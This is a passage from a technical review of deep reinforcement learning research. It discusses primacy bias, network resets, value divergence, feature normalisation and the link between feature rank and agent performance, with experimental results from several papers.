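draws. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) proves a bound of this form for the earliest transition. After a million steps, the first transition has had about $14\beta$ draws, and one that arrived halfway through has had $0.7\beta$. The oldest tenth of the data accounts for a third of all draws, and the newest tenth for about half a per cent.

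These shares do not depend on the replay ratio, so they cannot by themselves explain why high ratios do more harm. But an agent with a high ratio also makes many more updates while its buffer is still small. At a ratio of 32, an agent has made 32,000 updates by the time it has seen 1,000 transitions.

### A hundred transitions, 100,000 updates

Nikishin and colleagues tested an extreme case of this overfitting, which they call heavy priming. They trained SAC on quadruped-run, a DeepMind Control Suite task in which a simulated four-legged robot must run. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. The other collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then trained normally. It had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

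The experiment shows that too much training at the start can do lasting damage, and that plenty of new data may not repair it. It does not show that overfitting caused the damage, because the researchers did not measure the network's error on transitions it had not trained on. Other researchers have since attributed the damage to value divergence. The experiment also did not include an agent that trained equally hard on 100 transitions from later in training, so the damage may have come from the small number of transitions rather than their timing.

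Another result fits poorly with the overfitting account. Nikishin and colleagues tried L2 regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting that penalises large weights, at eleven strengths from $10^{-5}$ to 1, and the primed agent did not recover at any of them.

In the second experiment, they trained SAC on the same task with 9 updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to an agent that was identical except for its fresh weights. This agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from them. This makes poor data, the second half of the vicious circle, look less important than the first half.

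However, the result fits any theory in which the damage is in the weights, including capacity loss and value divergence. The fresh agent also differed in making its first updates on a full buffer instead of a handful of transitions. This should help under the primacy account, but a large buffer might equally protect an agent from value divergence.

### Measuring the overfitting

Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, measured the error on held-out data. They also recorded the experience of a SAC agent that used resets, then trained new SAC agents on it, in its original order, at replay ratios of 1, 3, 9 and 20. The new agents had no influence on which data was collected. On fish-swim, where the agent steers a simulated fish, performance still fell as the ratio rose, so poor data collection alone cannot explain the failure.

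The researchers then shuffled the recording, so the first transitions an agent saw were a random sample of the whole run, including its competent later part. High ratios still did just as much harm. If overfitting is the cause, the agents must be overfitting to a small sample, whether or not it comes from unskilled play.

The TD error on held-out transitions rose with the ratio, while the error on the training data fell at every ratio except 20. Li and colleagues also tested how well they could pick the best of the four agents by held-out error. On fish-swim, the agent with the lowest held-out error had an average rank of 1.36, where 1 is best, while the agents picked by three other measures averaged 2.2 to 2.4. Over seven tasks the advantage was much smaller, 1.61 against 1.70 to 1.82. Resets, dropout and several other regularisers lowered the held-out error.

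This is the best evidence that something like overfitting occurs, but held-out TD error is an imperfect measure of it. The error can rise just because the value estimates have grown or shifted. Li and colleagues say that this makes overfitting hard to quantify, and that high values for actions missing from the data may contribute to the rise. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) attributes the rise to the target network. Updates that fit the training data eventually change the targets on unseen transitions too, and can move them away from the current predictions. The paper finds that larger networks generally have lower held-out error, whereas in classical overfitting extra capacity tends to increase it.

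In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model that predicts what its actions will do. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, found that resetting the agent in this setting made performance worse, while resetting the world model improved it. A world model normally learns from recorded outcomes, not from its own value estimates, so early data can apparently do harm without bootstrapping, although this may not be the same harm that occurs in a critic.

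### Resetting the network and keeping the data

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy is to re-initialise some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. They tested it on three agents, SAC, SPR and DrQ. SPR is a descendant of Rainbow that also learns to predict its own future features, and DrQ learns to control simulated robots from images. They tested SPR on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, per game.

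The scores in the table are interquartile means, which average the middle half of all runs. Atari scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1, and the control tasks have a maximum of 1,000. Each score is the best over several replay ratios and target lengths.

| Agent | Tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
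| SAC | 10 control tasks | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The gains from resets range from 26 to 34 per cent. The evidence is weakest for SAC, whose 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap (389 to 609 without resets, 549 to 753 with them).

How much of the network to reset depends on how hard the features are to relearn. Resetting all of SPR's network clearly hurt it, probably because good features for Atari screens take a long time to learn. SAC receives joint positions and speeds directly, so its whole network can be reset. In DrQ, resetting the critic mattered most. Resetting Adam's running averages made almost no difference, since they adapt within about a thousand updates. Resetting to the agent's original starting weights worked as well as drawing new ones, so the problem was not an unlucky initialization.

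Resetting the network works well only if the agent keeps its replay buffer. When the researchers emptied the buffer at each reset, DrQ had to learn almost from scratch. With the buffer intact, SAC recovered within a few thousand steps on cheetah-run, a task it could already do. Keeping the data through a reset also corrects most of the imbalance between old and new experience. If an agent resets at step 800,000 and trains until step 1,000,000, the oldest tenth of the data supplies about 11 per cent of the new network's training draws, compared with a third without a reset.

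Resets helped more at higher replay ratios. These are SAC's scores with ordinary one-step targets:

| Replay ratio | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At a ratio of 1, resets lowered the score. Most of the large gains further down the table come from avoiding a collapse, and at a ratio of 256 the agent with resets did only slightly better than plain SAC with one update per step. Still, the results support the primacy account in one respect, since many updates seem to do much less harm when the buffer is already large. At a ratio of 32, each new network performed well even though it went through 6.4 million updates before the next reset.

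The benefit of resets also grew when the targets summed more real rewards before bootstrapping. SPR gained nothing from resets with 3-step targets but up to 40 per cent with 20-step targets. Nikishin and colleagues had predicted this, because longer targets are noisier and so easier to overfit. Longer targets also give less weight to the network's own estimate, but with a discount factor of 0.99 that weight is still 0.82 after 20 steps.

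Dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered SAC's score from 501 to 219, and L2 regularisation lowered it to 412. Both also made DrQ worse. Nikishin and colleagues conclude that resets suit this special form of overfitting better than general-purpose regularisers do. The results could also mean that resets work mainly by repairing something other than overfitting.

### Collapsed and diverging critics

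Two of DrQ's failures suggest that it overfit its earliest data. In one task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart and received a reward only when it succeeded. Its critic collapsed to a trivial solution and learned nothing more. About 2 per cent of the trajectories in the buffer reached the goal, so the agent had not simply failed to find the reward. In the other task, where a two-legged robot had to stand up, the critic's value estimates diverged and had not recovered after hundreds of thousands more steps. DrQ scored almost nothing in both runs without resets and learned a nearly optimal policy with them. Nikishin and colleagues report that such failures were common.

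The collapsed critic resembles the loss of features that Lyle and colleagues found in games with sparse rewards. A reset can fix feature loss, value divergence or overfitting, because it discards the faulty weights. The success of resets therefore strongly suggests that the problem is in the weights, but does little to show which problem it is.

### Resets at high replay ratios

If an agent resets every 200,000 steps, a high replay ratio means far more updates between resets. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues fix the number of updates between resets instead, so an agent with twice the ratio resets twice as often. This let them train with about ten times as many updates as usual and improve scores on both benchmarks. Their explanation had also shifted, and was closer to a theory of plasticity loss than to one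 about early data in particular. They write on their poster that every update uses up some of a network's ability to learn and generalise, and that a high ratio exhausts it before the agent has collected enough data.

Their Atari agent, SR-SPR, fully resets its last layers but moves the earlier, image-processing layers only 20 per cent of the way towards random weights. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) raised this to 50 per cent for a larger network, BBF, and reset it every 40,000 updates. At a replay ratio of 8, BBF's interquartile mean on Atari 100k was above 1, the human score, after about 10 hours of training on half a graphics processor. Removing the resets clearly hurt performance. Weight decay, a relative of L2 regularisation, also helped BBF, especially at the higher replay ratio, so ordinary regularisation can be useful in these agents.

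The advantage of resets may not last. When Schwarzer and colleagues trained for a million steps at a ratio of 2, SR-SPR's lead over SPR, which has no resets, disappeared. This fits the primacy account if the bias matters mainly while data are scarce, but both agents were improving little by then, and other limits may have hidden the difference.

Strong agents still use resets, but resets do not make every large network trainable. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) widened BBF to about five times its size, and its score at a replay ratio of 2 fell from 0.84 to 0.72. Five separate BBF networks with about the same total size scored 0.96 by averaging their value estimates, but they needed eight times as much computation as one of them alone. The researchers suggest that the wide network overfitted, but they did not measure this.

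### Drops in performance after a reset

A newly reset agent performs badly until it has relearned its task, which could be dangerous for a real robot or car. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, therefore train several agents and reset them in turn. Each agent proposes an action, the critic that has gone longest without a reset scores the proposals, and the system picks high-scoring ones more often. Kim and colleagues also found that plain resets had little effect at low replay ratios, with DQN, or in maze-like tasks that require a lot of exploration.

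A freshly reset agent in such an ensemble still acts occasionally. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and Castro da Silva, 2026) prevents this with two networks that take turns acting. While one acts, the other only learns from the shared buffer. At each switch, the acting network is reset and becomes the learner. With a replay ratio of 4, a reset network trains for 25,000 steps, or 100,000 updates, before it acts.

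The table gives returns averaged over the whole of training and over four control tasks, so temporary drops lower the score.

| Replay ratio | SAC | Plain resets | Reset ensemble | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 467 | 510 | 543 |
| 4 | 409 | 565 | 585 | 617 |

At a ratio of 1, the lead of plain resets over SAC comes mainly from quadruped-run. On cheetah-run, resets reduced the average return from 616 to 530. AltNet did about as well when its two networks together had only as many weights as SAC's, so its advantage does not come from extra capacity.

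*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that higher replay ratios require more frequent resets to keep training stable, but that resets may permanently lower performance by destroying useful structure in the weights.

### Damage later in training

Agents can still need resets once their buffers are large, which suggests that overfitting to the earliest data isn't the whole problem. Nikishin and colleagues found that the first reset usually helped DrQ most and was sometimes enough, but that some tasks needed more. When Maheshwari and colleagues stopped AltNet's resets after 400,000 steps on quadruped-run and kept the full buffer, performance declined. By then the networks had restarted with plenty of varied data, so overfitting to the first few transitions is unlikely to explain the decline.

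They also tested PPO, an algorithm that discards its data after each round of updates. On a walking task lasting 10 million steps, PPO improved and then got worse, while AltNet's version of PPO reached nearly twice the return and held it. PPO cannot keep training on old transitions, so its decline shows that a network can deteriorate without a replay buffer that favours them.

Bordne and Biedenkapp provide some evidence on the other side. They repeatedly tested how well SAC's critic could fit small random changes to its own predictions, and found that it lost plasticity fastest at the start of training. With periodic resets, each new network lost less plasticity than the one before, until the networks lost almost none between resets. We would expect this pattern if training on a small buffer causes most of the plasticity loss.

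They also reasoned that random errors in an agent's observations should average out if all samples count equally, but not if early samples count for more. In that case, resets should help more as the noise increases. Across three control tasks, the relative advantage of resets grew with noise in the observations. Resets also helped when the noise was in the actions, but their advantage did not grow with it. Adding layer normalisation to resets made the agents perform worse at every level of observation noise, although it helped plain SAC on the harder tasks.

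## The case that growing value estimates cause the failure

Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, found that the value estimates of heavily trained SAC agents often rise far above any return the agents could obtain, even for actions stored in the replay buffer. An agent that overfits a small set of transitions should at least value those transitions correctly, so Hussing and colleagues attribute much of what Nikishin and colleagues called primacy bias to value divergence. On this view, a reset helps mainly because it discards the inflated estimates.

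### How the estimates run away

SAC's value estimates can grow because its targets depend on actions that the replay buffer may not contain. The targets use the current actor's choice in the next state, but the buffer holds the choices of older actors. The agent may never have tried the current choice in that state, which leaves no training example to correct its value. The actor is also trained to choose actions that the critic rates highly, so it tends to choose ones that the critic overestimates. The overestimate enters the target, and training on that target raises the critic's value for the recorded action. If the network generalizes from the recorded action to the untried one, the same update raises the untried action's value too, and the next target is higher still.

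Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, worked out when this loop runs away. They use the same kernel as St-Arnaud and colleagues, here written $k$, which measures how much an update on one input changes the estimate at another. For a single recorded pair $x$ and the pair $x^*$ that supplies its target, the error grows when

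$$\gamma\,k(x^*,x) > k(x,x)$$

Suppose the estimate is 18 and the target is 20.8. An update meant to reduce the error raises the estimate by 1, but also raises the estimate at $x^*$ by 1.2. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the target rises by 1.19, so the error grows from 2.8 to 2.99. For the last layer's weights alone, $k$ is the dot product of the features, and the inequality becomes the condition under which *DR3* predicts that linear TD learning fails to converge, applied to one transition. The newer analysis covers all the layers and does not require the TD error to be near zero.

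A feedback loop can raise value estimates without making them diverge. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes one in Atari agents, where a reward raises the value of the same action in two successive states. If the two estimates stay equal, replaying that transition drives them towards $r/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for a reward of 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. This limit is finite, though it may be much too high. If the second estimate always stays 2 per cent above the first, the estimates grow without limit, because $0.99 \times 1.02$ is greater than 1.

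Ordinary ReLU networks are prone to runaway growth in value estimates because they become linear far from their training data. In a two-layer example, Yue and colleagues found that when the output at the point (0.1, 0.2) changed, the output at (4, 4) changed about 4.5 times as much. With layer normalisation, a change at one point had less effect on points farther away. When offline agents diverged, their chosen actions also moved to the edge of the permitted range, where the amplification is strongest.

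The theory predicts when and how fast the value estimates diverge. With plain gradient descent and a two-layer critic, the values should become infinite at a definite time. Yue and colleagues fitted their formula to steps 450 to 500 of one run and predicted a breakdown at step 605, which is when it happened. With Adam, the size of the weights should grow in proportion to time, and the values as time to the power of the number of layers. A three-layer critic's estimates should therefore grow with the cube of the time since divergence began, and they did so in the experiments. However, the analysis has no target network and does not extend to online learning, where new transitions keep disturbing the steady conditions it assumes.

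*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the role of unseen actions in a toy problem where SAC's buffer contained actions from only part of the available range. An actor that chose from a narrow range still learned to behave correctly. When the actor sampled more widely, the critic had to evaluate actions for which it had no data, and the critic's values diverged.

Large errors then produce large gradients, which can grow further as they pass back through the layers. Adam's running averages carry these gradients into later updates. Hussing and colleagues suspect this spreads bad values faster, even to actions in the data. The averages could also slow recovery. At its usual setting, Adam's average of squared gradients needs nearly 14,000 updates to decay from a million to 1 after a weight's gradient drops from 1,000 to 1. For most of that time, Adam takes unusually small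 steps. This is unlikely to be the main damage, since Nikishin and colleagues found that clearing the averages at a reset made almost no difference.

### The priming experiment, repeated

Hussing and colleagues repeated Nikishin and colleagues' priming experiment on finger-spin, a task in which a simulated finger has to spin an object on a hinge. They collected 1,000 transitions with random actions, trained SAC on them for 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates, and then let training continue normally. Longer priming produced higher value estimates and lower returns. Many agents eventually learned, but only after a long delay. Nikishin and colleagues' agent had not recovered after almost a million steps, but it had a different task and was primed on a tenth as many transitions, so the two results are compatible.

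The researchers then changed one part of the priming stage at a time:

| Change during priming | Effect on the value estimates |
|---|---|
| Keep the actor close to recorded actions | Much less divergence, but some remains |
| L2 regularisation or dropout | Somewhat less divergence |
| Gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam | Almost no divergence |
| RMSProp instead of Adam | More divergence |
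| Normalise the critic's features | No divergence |

The first change supports the proposed trigger most directly, because it reduces the critic's exposure to unseen actions without changing the data. Overestimation from taking a maximum over noisy estimates is not enough to explain the result, since SAC already trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets.

The optimiser comparison is harder to interpret. RMSProp keeps Adam's average of squared gradients but not its average of the gradients themselves, so the researchers blame the squared average. But according to Yue and colleagues' theory, plain gradient descent can also diverge, and in finite time. It may not have moved the critic far enough in 100,000 updates to diverge. The result also required ELU units, a smoother alternative to ReLU. With ReLU units, the actor diverged instead.

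The priming runs also connect divergence to lost expressivity. In three runs with 75,000 priming updates, srank fell as the value estimates diverged. Once they saw new data, some agents regained rank and continued learning, while others stayed at a very low rank and had trouble learning at all. Value divergence may therefore start the damage, and rank collapse may determine whether it lasts, but three runs are too few to establish that order.

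Divergence also occurs in ordinary training. At a replay ratio of 32 on humanoid-run, where a simulated human has to run, the value estimates of five SAC agents diverged at different times, some well after the start. The critic's loss on its own training data grew very large at the same time, whereas overfitting would make that loss small. The late divergences also count against an explanation based only on the earliest data. Hussing and colleagues suspect that divergence depends on how well the buffer covers the possible states and actions. Overfitting may still occur separately. Divergence would keep the training error from falling, but in Li and colleagues' fish-swim experiment the error failed to fall only at the highest replay ratio.

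### Keeping the features on the unit ball

Hussing and colleagues' remedy divides the critic's feature vector by its length before the last layer reads it:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbf{w}^\top \frac{\phi(s,a)}{\|\phi(s,a)\|}$$

Normalisation divides the features by their length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The estimate can then never exceed the length of the last layer's weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, so large values require large weights in that layer. In a three-layer ReLU critic without biases, doubling every weight normally multiplies the output by eight. With normalised features it only doubles the output, because the scale of the first two layers' weights no longer affects the scale of the output.

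The method does not guarantee small gradients. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the normalised feature vector, the gradient of the normalisation step is

$$\frac{I - \mathbf{u}\mathbf{u}^\top}{\|\phi\|}$$

which becomes large when the original features are very short. In practice this did not cause trouble. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with normalised features began to learn at once. Its estimates also settled at about a tenth of the undiscounted reward per 1,000-step episode, which is plausible at $\gamma = 0.99$.

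On DMC15-500k, a set of DeepMind Control tasks with 500,000 steps each, normalised SAC clearly outperformed ordinary SAC without resets at replay ratios of 8 and 32. At a ratio of 8, its mean and interquartile mean scores roughly matched those of SAC with resets at a ratio of 32, which makes four times as many updates. High replay ratios evidently do not always require resets.

But the normalised agent did slightly worse at a ratio of 32 than at 8. Resetting only its actor recovered much of the lost performance, and resetting the actor and critic together gave the best mean and interquartile mean of all the agents, so critic divergence cannot be the only problem. On hopper-hop, a task for a one-legged robot, the remaining problem may have been pessimism, because the normalised agent got stuck with two critics but learned better than SAC with resets when it used one. A single critic made learning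 unstable in some other tasks.

The results are most striking on the dog tasks, which involve controlling a simulated dog with many joints. SAC with resets did no better than random behaviour on these tasks. With normalised features, SAC performed very well at a replay ratio of 1, so ordinary SAC can fail without heavy reuse of early data. At a ratio of 8, with resets added, SAC with normalised features matched the reported results of TD-MPC2, an agent that also learns a world model. Resets alone probably failed because the agent never collected useful experience for a fresh network to learn from. Hussing and colleagues note that tasks with small, uninformative early rewards seem especially likely to produce catastrophic divergence.

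Normalisation keeps wrong values from exploding but does not make them accurate. *MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) showed this using TD3 with a critic whose features were already bounded. TD3 is a relative of SAC whose actor picks a single action instead of sampling one. The researchers reset the simulator to held-out states from dog-walk, took the current actor's action and measured the critic's error on the resulting transitions. The error was larger on these transitions than on held-out recorded ones, and smallest on the training data. Overestimation also increased as the replay ratio rose from 1 to 8 and 16.

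Voelcker and colleagues then replaced 5 per cent of each training batch with a world model's predictions for the actor's current actions. On the dog tasks, higher replay ratios no longer hurt performance, and resets added little. When the generated data used random actions instead, performance fell almost to the level without generated data, so adding just any data would not have been enough. This is good evidence that value estimates for actions the actor chooses but has not tried are a major cause of instability in these tasks. They found no sign of primacy bias in their agent on these tasks, but they accept that Atari agents, which learn from images and often sparse rewards, may be different.

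### Rank, dormancy and growth in 612 runs

Most of these experiments test remedies, but Bu and colleagues asked which early symptoms predict that a critic will diverge. They analysed 612 runs, at least 67 of which repeated or continued others, of SAC and TD3 on five simulated robots at replay ratios of 2, 4, 8 and 16. As a deliberate stress test, they used critics with two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation. In 24 runs with a standard width of 256 and smaller batches, none diverged on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, within 40,000 steps at a ratio of 16, whereas all ten of the wide networks diverged within 30,000.

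The researchers stopped a run and counted it as divergent if its critic loss passed $10^8$ or its average absolute value estimate passed a million. Divergent runs nearly always reached the loss limit first, when their estimates were in the hundreds of thousands. For comparison, the median best return on Walker2d at a ratio of 4 was about 450 per episode.

The HalfCheetah critics show that dormancy can occur without divergence. They kept learning with more than three quarters of their counted units dormant, and none diverged at any replay ratio. At a ratio of 16, their value estimates stayed in the hundreds up to 60,000 steps.

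At a ratio of 4, 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs diverged within 80,000 steps. Because runs with identical settings had different outcomes, Bu and colleagues could test whether early measurements predicted which would diverge. Their main measure was how fast the logarithm of the average absolute value estimate grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000. No run in these groups diverged before step 33,000, and at step 15,000 the estimates of the runs that later diverged still had to grow by a median factor of 122 on Walker2d and 389 on Ant.

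Runs with faster early growth tended to diverge sooner. The concordance, the share of comparable pairs in which the run with faster early growth diverged first, was 0.78 on Walker2d and 0.98 on Ant, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The next table gives the area under the curve, which has the same scale, for predicting whether a run would diverge within 80,000 steps.

| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
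|---|---|---|
| Early growth of value estimates | 0.780 | 0.978 |
| Fall in rank after learning starts | 0.792 | 0.935 |
| Dormant fraction | 0.381 | 0.372 |

The dormancy scores are below 0.5 because of how the researchers fitted and tested the forecasts. Without that fitting, the scores were 0.530 and 0.431, no better than chance. The rank result is much less favourable to a theory that value growth alone causes the failure, because the fall in rank predicted divergence about as well as value growth did. In all 24 runs with more frequent measurements, the value estimates departed from their earlier pattern before the run diverged. Rank also did so in 14 of these runs, a median of 500 steps after the value estimates, but the difference was too small and variable to establish which changed first.

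The HalfCheetah runs provide only limited evidence about rank, because their critics hardly underwent the later loss of rank that predicted divergence on the other robots. The critics' effective rank fell by about 60 to 70 per cent from its peak, but nearly all of that drop happened as learning began, and the later fall was only 5 to 10 per cent. The runs do show that these critics did not diverge despite dormancy and an early loss of rank.

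With TD3 on Walker2d, however, divergence appeared only at a ratio of 16, and early growth predicted it no better than chance. Limiting the size of the critic's gradients did not prevent divergence in SAC. This is weak evidence against large gradients being part of the mechanism, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients and so largely cancels any steady reduction in their scale.

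### Divergence and actual performance

The forecast predicts when the value estimates will become enormous, not when the agent will start performing poorly. On Walker2d, the runs that later diverged had a median best return of 486, compared with 424 for the others, and early value growth was almost unrelated to the best return. Only one of the 64 runs ended with less than half its best average return. The program stopped each divergent run, so nobody knows how the agent would have performed afterwards.

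Growth is also sometimes reversible, although the title of Bu and colleagues' paper suggests otherwise. They continued eight Ant runs to 200,000 steps, and four diverged. In the other four, the estimates peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold, although three were rising again at the end. One longer HalfCheetah run fits the divergence account better. Its estimates passed 6,000, and its return fell from an earlier average of 932 to −355 at the end.

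Resets provide further evidence that divergence is not the whole problem. On HalfCheetah at a ratio of 16, agents with critic resets every 8,000 steps finished ahead of agents without resets in all six paired comparisons. Their median return over the last 10,000 steps was 877, compared with 491 without resets. Value estimates had not diverged in either group. The collapsed critics could still learn, but something other than divergence apparently limited them.

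Layer normalisation prevented divergence in Walker2d. Across 32 pairs of runs at a ratio of 4, none of the normalised critics diverged, while 17 of the ordinary ones did. But in the 15 pairs where neither critic diverged, the median return late in training was lower with normalisation (85) than without it (252). The runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so the normalised agents may have learned more slowly. The experiment also does not isolate value growth as the cause, because normalisation cut the median dormant fraction from 0.83 to zero and reduced the later fall in rank from 25 per cent to 5 per cent.

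Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked the largest value estimates and the critic's plasticity separately in standard-sized SAC agents. On quadruped-run, the task in the original priming experiment, strong observation noise made the estimates diverge, and training did not recover. On humanoid-walk, the same noise caused no comparable divergence, and ordinary SAC scored about the same at the end as SAC with resets, layer normalisation or both. They conclude that divergence causes sudden, catastrophic failures, while plasticity loss and overfitting to early samples tend to lower performance gradually. In their experiments, layer normalisation mainly prevented divergence and allowed some plasticity loss, whereas resets limited both.

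## Whether low rank harms performance

Low rank is the oldest explanation for why some agents learn poorly even though their value estimates never diverge. Kumar and colleagues and Lyle and colleagues argue that a network with low-rank features cannot separate states well enough to give them different values. Gulcehre and colleagues reply that low rank is often harmless. Most details of a game screen don't affect its value, so a network may lose rank because it has learned to ignore them. They also found that other choices, such as the learning rate, change rank and performance together, which could make low rank look harmful when it isn't.

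Research on supervised learning supports the idea that losing rank can be useful. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effective rank of a network's features falls sharply early in training. In its largest network for classifying handwritten digits, the rank fell by a factor of up to 300, and the paper ties this fall to tighter bounds on the error on new data. But the labels in that work never change, whereas TD targets do. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) argues that the same kind of collapse helps a network generalise on a fixed task but also pushes it towards plasticity loss. If so, both sides could be partly right, and the dispute depends on whether real agents lose enough rank to harm their performance.

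### Correlations in narrow and broad sweeps

Gulcehre and colleagues tested what they call the rank collapse hypothesis, that agents perform poorly because their rank collapses. They acknowledge that Kumar and colleagues had not explicitly made this causal claim. They trained agents offline on bsuite (a collection of very small diagnostic tasks), Atari, and DeepMind Lab, where the agent sees only part of its surroundings and needs a memory.

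"An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL" first reports a narrow sweep on Atari, with one algorithm, batches of 32 transitions and a few learning rates. Networks with higher srank at the end of training tended to score better. With more models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some networks with collapsed rank scored as well as the best in the narrow sweep, and some with high rank played badly. In DeepMind Lab, there was no strong correlation for any of three versions of R2D2, an agent with a recurrent memory.

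These counterexamples show that low rank does not always hurt performance and that high rank is not enough for good performance. The lack of correlation in the broad sweep is weaker evidence, because mixing different kinds of networks can hide a relationship that holds within each kind.

### Three phases of training

Gulcehre and colleagues also found that low rank can indicate different things at different stages of training. When they trained offline DQN with ReLU units, srank fell within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, and then slowly recovered. This early collapse did not reduce the agent's score, which was low anyway. They suggest that rank falls early because gradient descent first learns simple functions, which need few features.

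In the second phase, srank rose and usually levelled off while the agent learned the behaviours that earn high returns. If training went on long enough, a third phase often followed in which srank collapsed again, often to 1, and the score usually collapsed too.

The late collapse came with many dead ReLU units, which output zero on every state, but the early one did not. A layer with $D$ units, $\eta$ of them dead, has a rank of at most $D - \eta$, so 500 dead units out of 512 leave a rank of at most 12. Gulcehre and colleagues believe that dead units cause both the low rank and the poor performance in the third phase. Low rank would then be a symptom, although the obvious way dead units could do harm is by removing features. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the problem starts with wrong estimates for actions missing from the data. In most games, networks with larger value errors had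 lower rank, which fits this explanation but does not show whether the errors or the low rank came first.

The agent trained on Ms. Pac-Man went through all three phases, but the agent trained on the Ice Hockey dataset, which consists mostly of random play, never left the first.

The learning rate determines how quickly an agent moves through the phases. Gulcehre and colleagues compared twelve learning rates and found low srank at both ends of the range. Networks with the lowest rates were still in the first phase, while those with the highest had already reached the third. With longer training, the highest ranks occurred at lower learning rates. A researcher who measures rank only at the end of training can therefore confuse a network that has barely begun to learn with one that has broken down.

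Rank can still be informative when other settings are fixed. The researchers tried choosing the learning rate with the highest srank, without looking at scores. After 2 million updates, the average regret (the shortfall from the best choice) was 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the network with the fewest dead units. Lower is better, although the paper's definition reverses the scale. After 20 million updates, when most networks had collapsed, the average regret was 0.40 using srank and 0.25 using the count of dead units.

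### Estimating the effect of rank

Gulcehre and colleagues drew up a causal model to separate cause from correlation. The experimenter chooses the task, architecture, learning rate and length of training, all of which can affect both rank and score. Other factors that may affect both, such as dead units and the size of the weights, change during training. The disputed effect is that of rank on score when all these factors are held fixed.

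Researchers cannot simply set the rank of a trained network in such an experiment, because rank depends on all the weights that produce the features. A change in training that changes the rank therefore usually changes other things too. The singular-value penalty, for example, also restrains the size of the features. The paper's stated reason is instead that rank is a continuous variable, which is odd because srank is a whole number.

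The researchers therefore divided their trained networks at a threshold $\tau$ and compared the average scores of the two groups:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \mathrm{srank} > \tau] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \mathrm{srank} \le \tau]$$

They call this an average treatment effect but concede that hidden factors can confound it. The comparison is observational, because nobody assigned the networks to high or low rank.

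They trained 256 configurations for 2 million updates on the games Asterix, where rewards are frequent, and Gravitar, where they are rare. The table gives the difference in normalised score between high-rank and low-rank networks. The threshold between low and high rank separates the lowest quarter from the rest in the first column of results, and the top 5 per cent from the rest in the last.

| Game and units | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
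|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix, ReLU | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.112 | 0.110 |
| Asterix, tanh | −0.014 | 0.009 | −0.005 | 0.020 |
| Asterix, both | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.005 | −0.031 |
| Gravitar, ReLU | 1.654 | 1.146 | 1.105 | 1.688 |
| Gravitar, tanh | 0.028 | 0.185 | 0.242 | 0.054 |
| Gravitar, both | 0.954 | 0.569 | 0.496 | 0.412 |

All eight differences are positive and statistically significant for ReLU networks, but only three of the eight are for tanh networks. The test is one-sided and detects only benefits of high rank. It therefore gives a p-value of 0.999 for tanh networks on Asterix, where those above the lowest threshold did slightly but reliably worse than those below it (−0.014, with a margin of error of 0.004).

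Pooling ReLU and tanh networks can hide a relationship between rank and performance. In the Asterix rows, high rank goes with a gain of about 0.1 among ReLU networks, but with almost no gain when tanh networks are included. Gulcehre and colleagues looked for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears when the groups are combined, and ruled it out because their subgroups had no consistent trend. That conclusion is reasonable for networks in general, but it does not settle whether low rank harms ReLU networks, the kind Kumar and colleagues mostly studied.

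The researchers also measured how much each change in training affected the final srank. They started from a ReLU network trained on all the Asterix data with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$.

| Change | Effect on srank |
|---|---|
| tanh units instead of ReLU | +67.0 ± 7.1 |
| Learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ | −54.2 ± 7.5 |
| Target network refreshed every 200 updates instead of 2,500 | −15.2 ± 8.2 |
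| SAM, a method that favours flat regions of the loss landscape | −10.1 ± 8.3 |
| CURL, an added loss for recognising altered copies of a screen | +8.1 ± 8.3 |
| 5 per cent of the data | +5.1 ± 8.3 |

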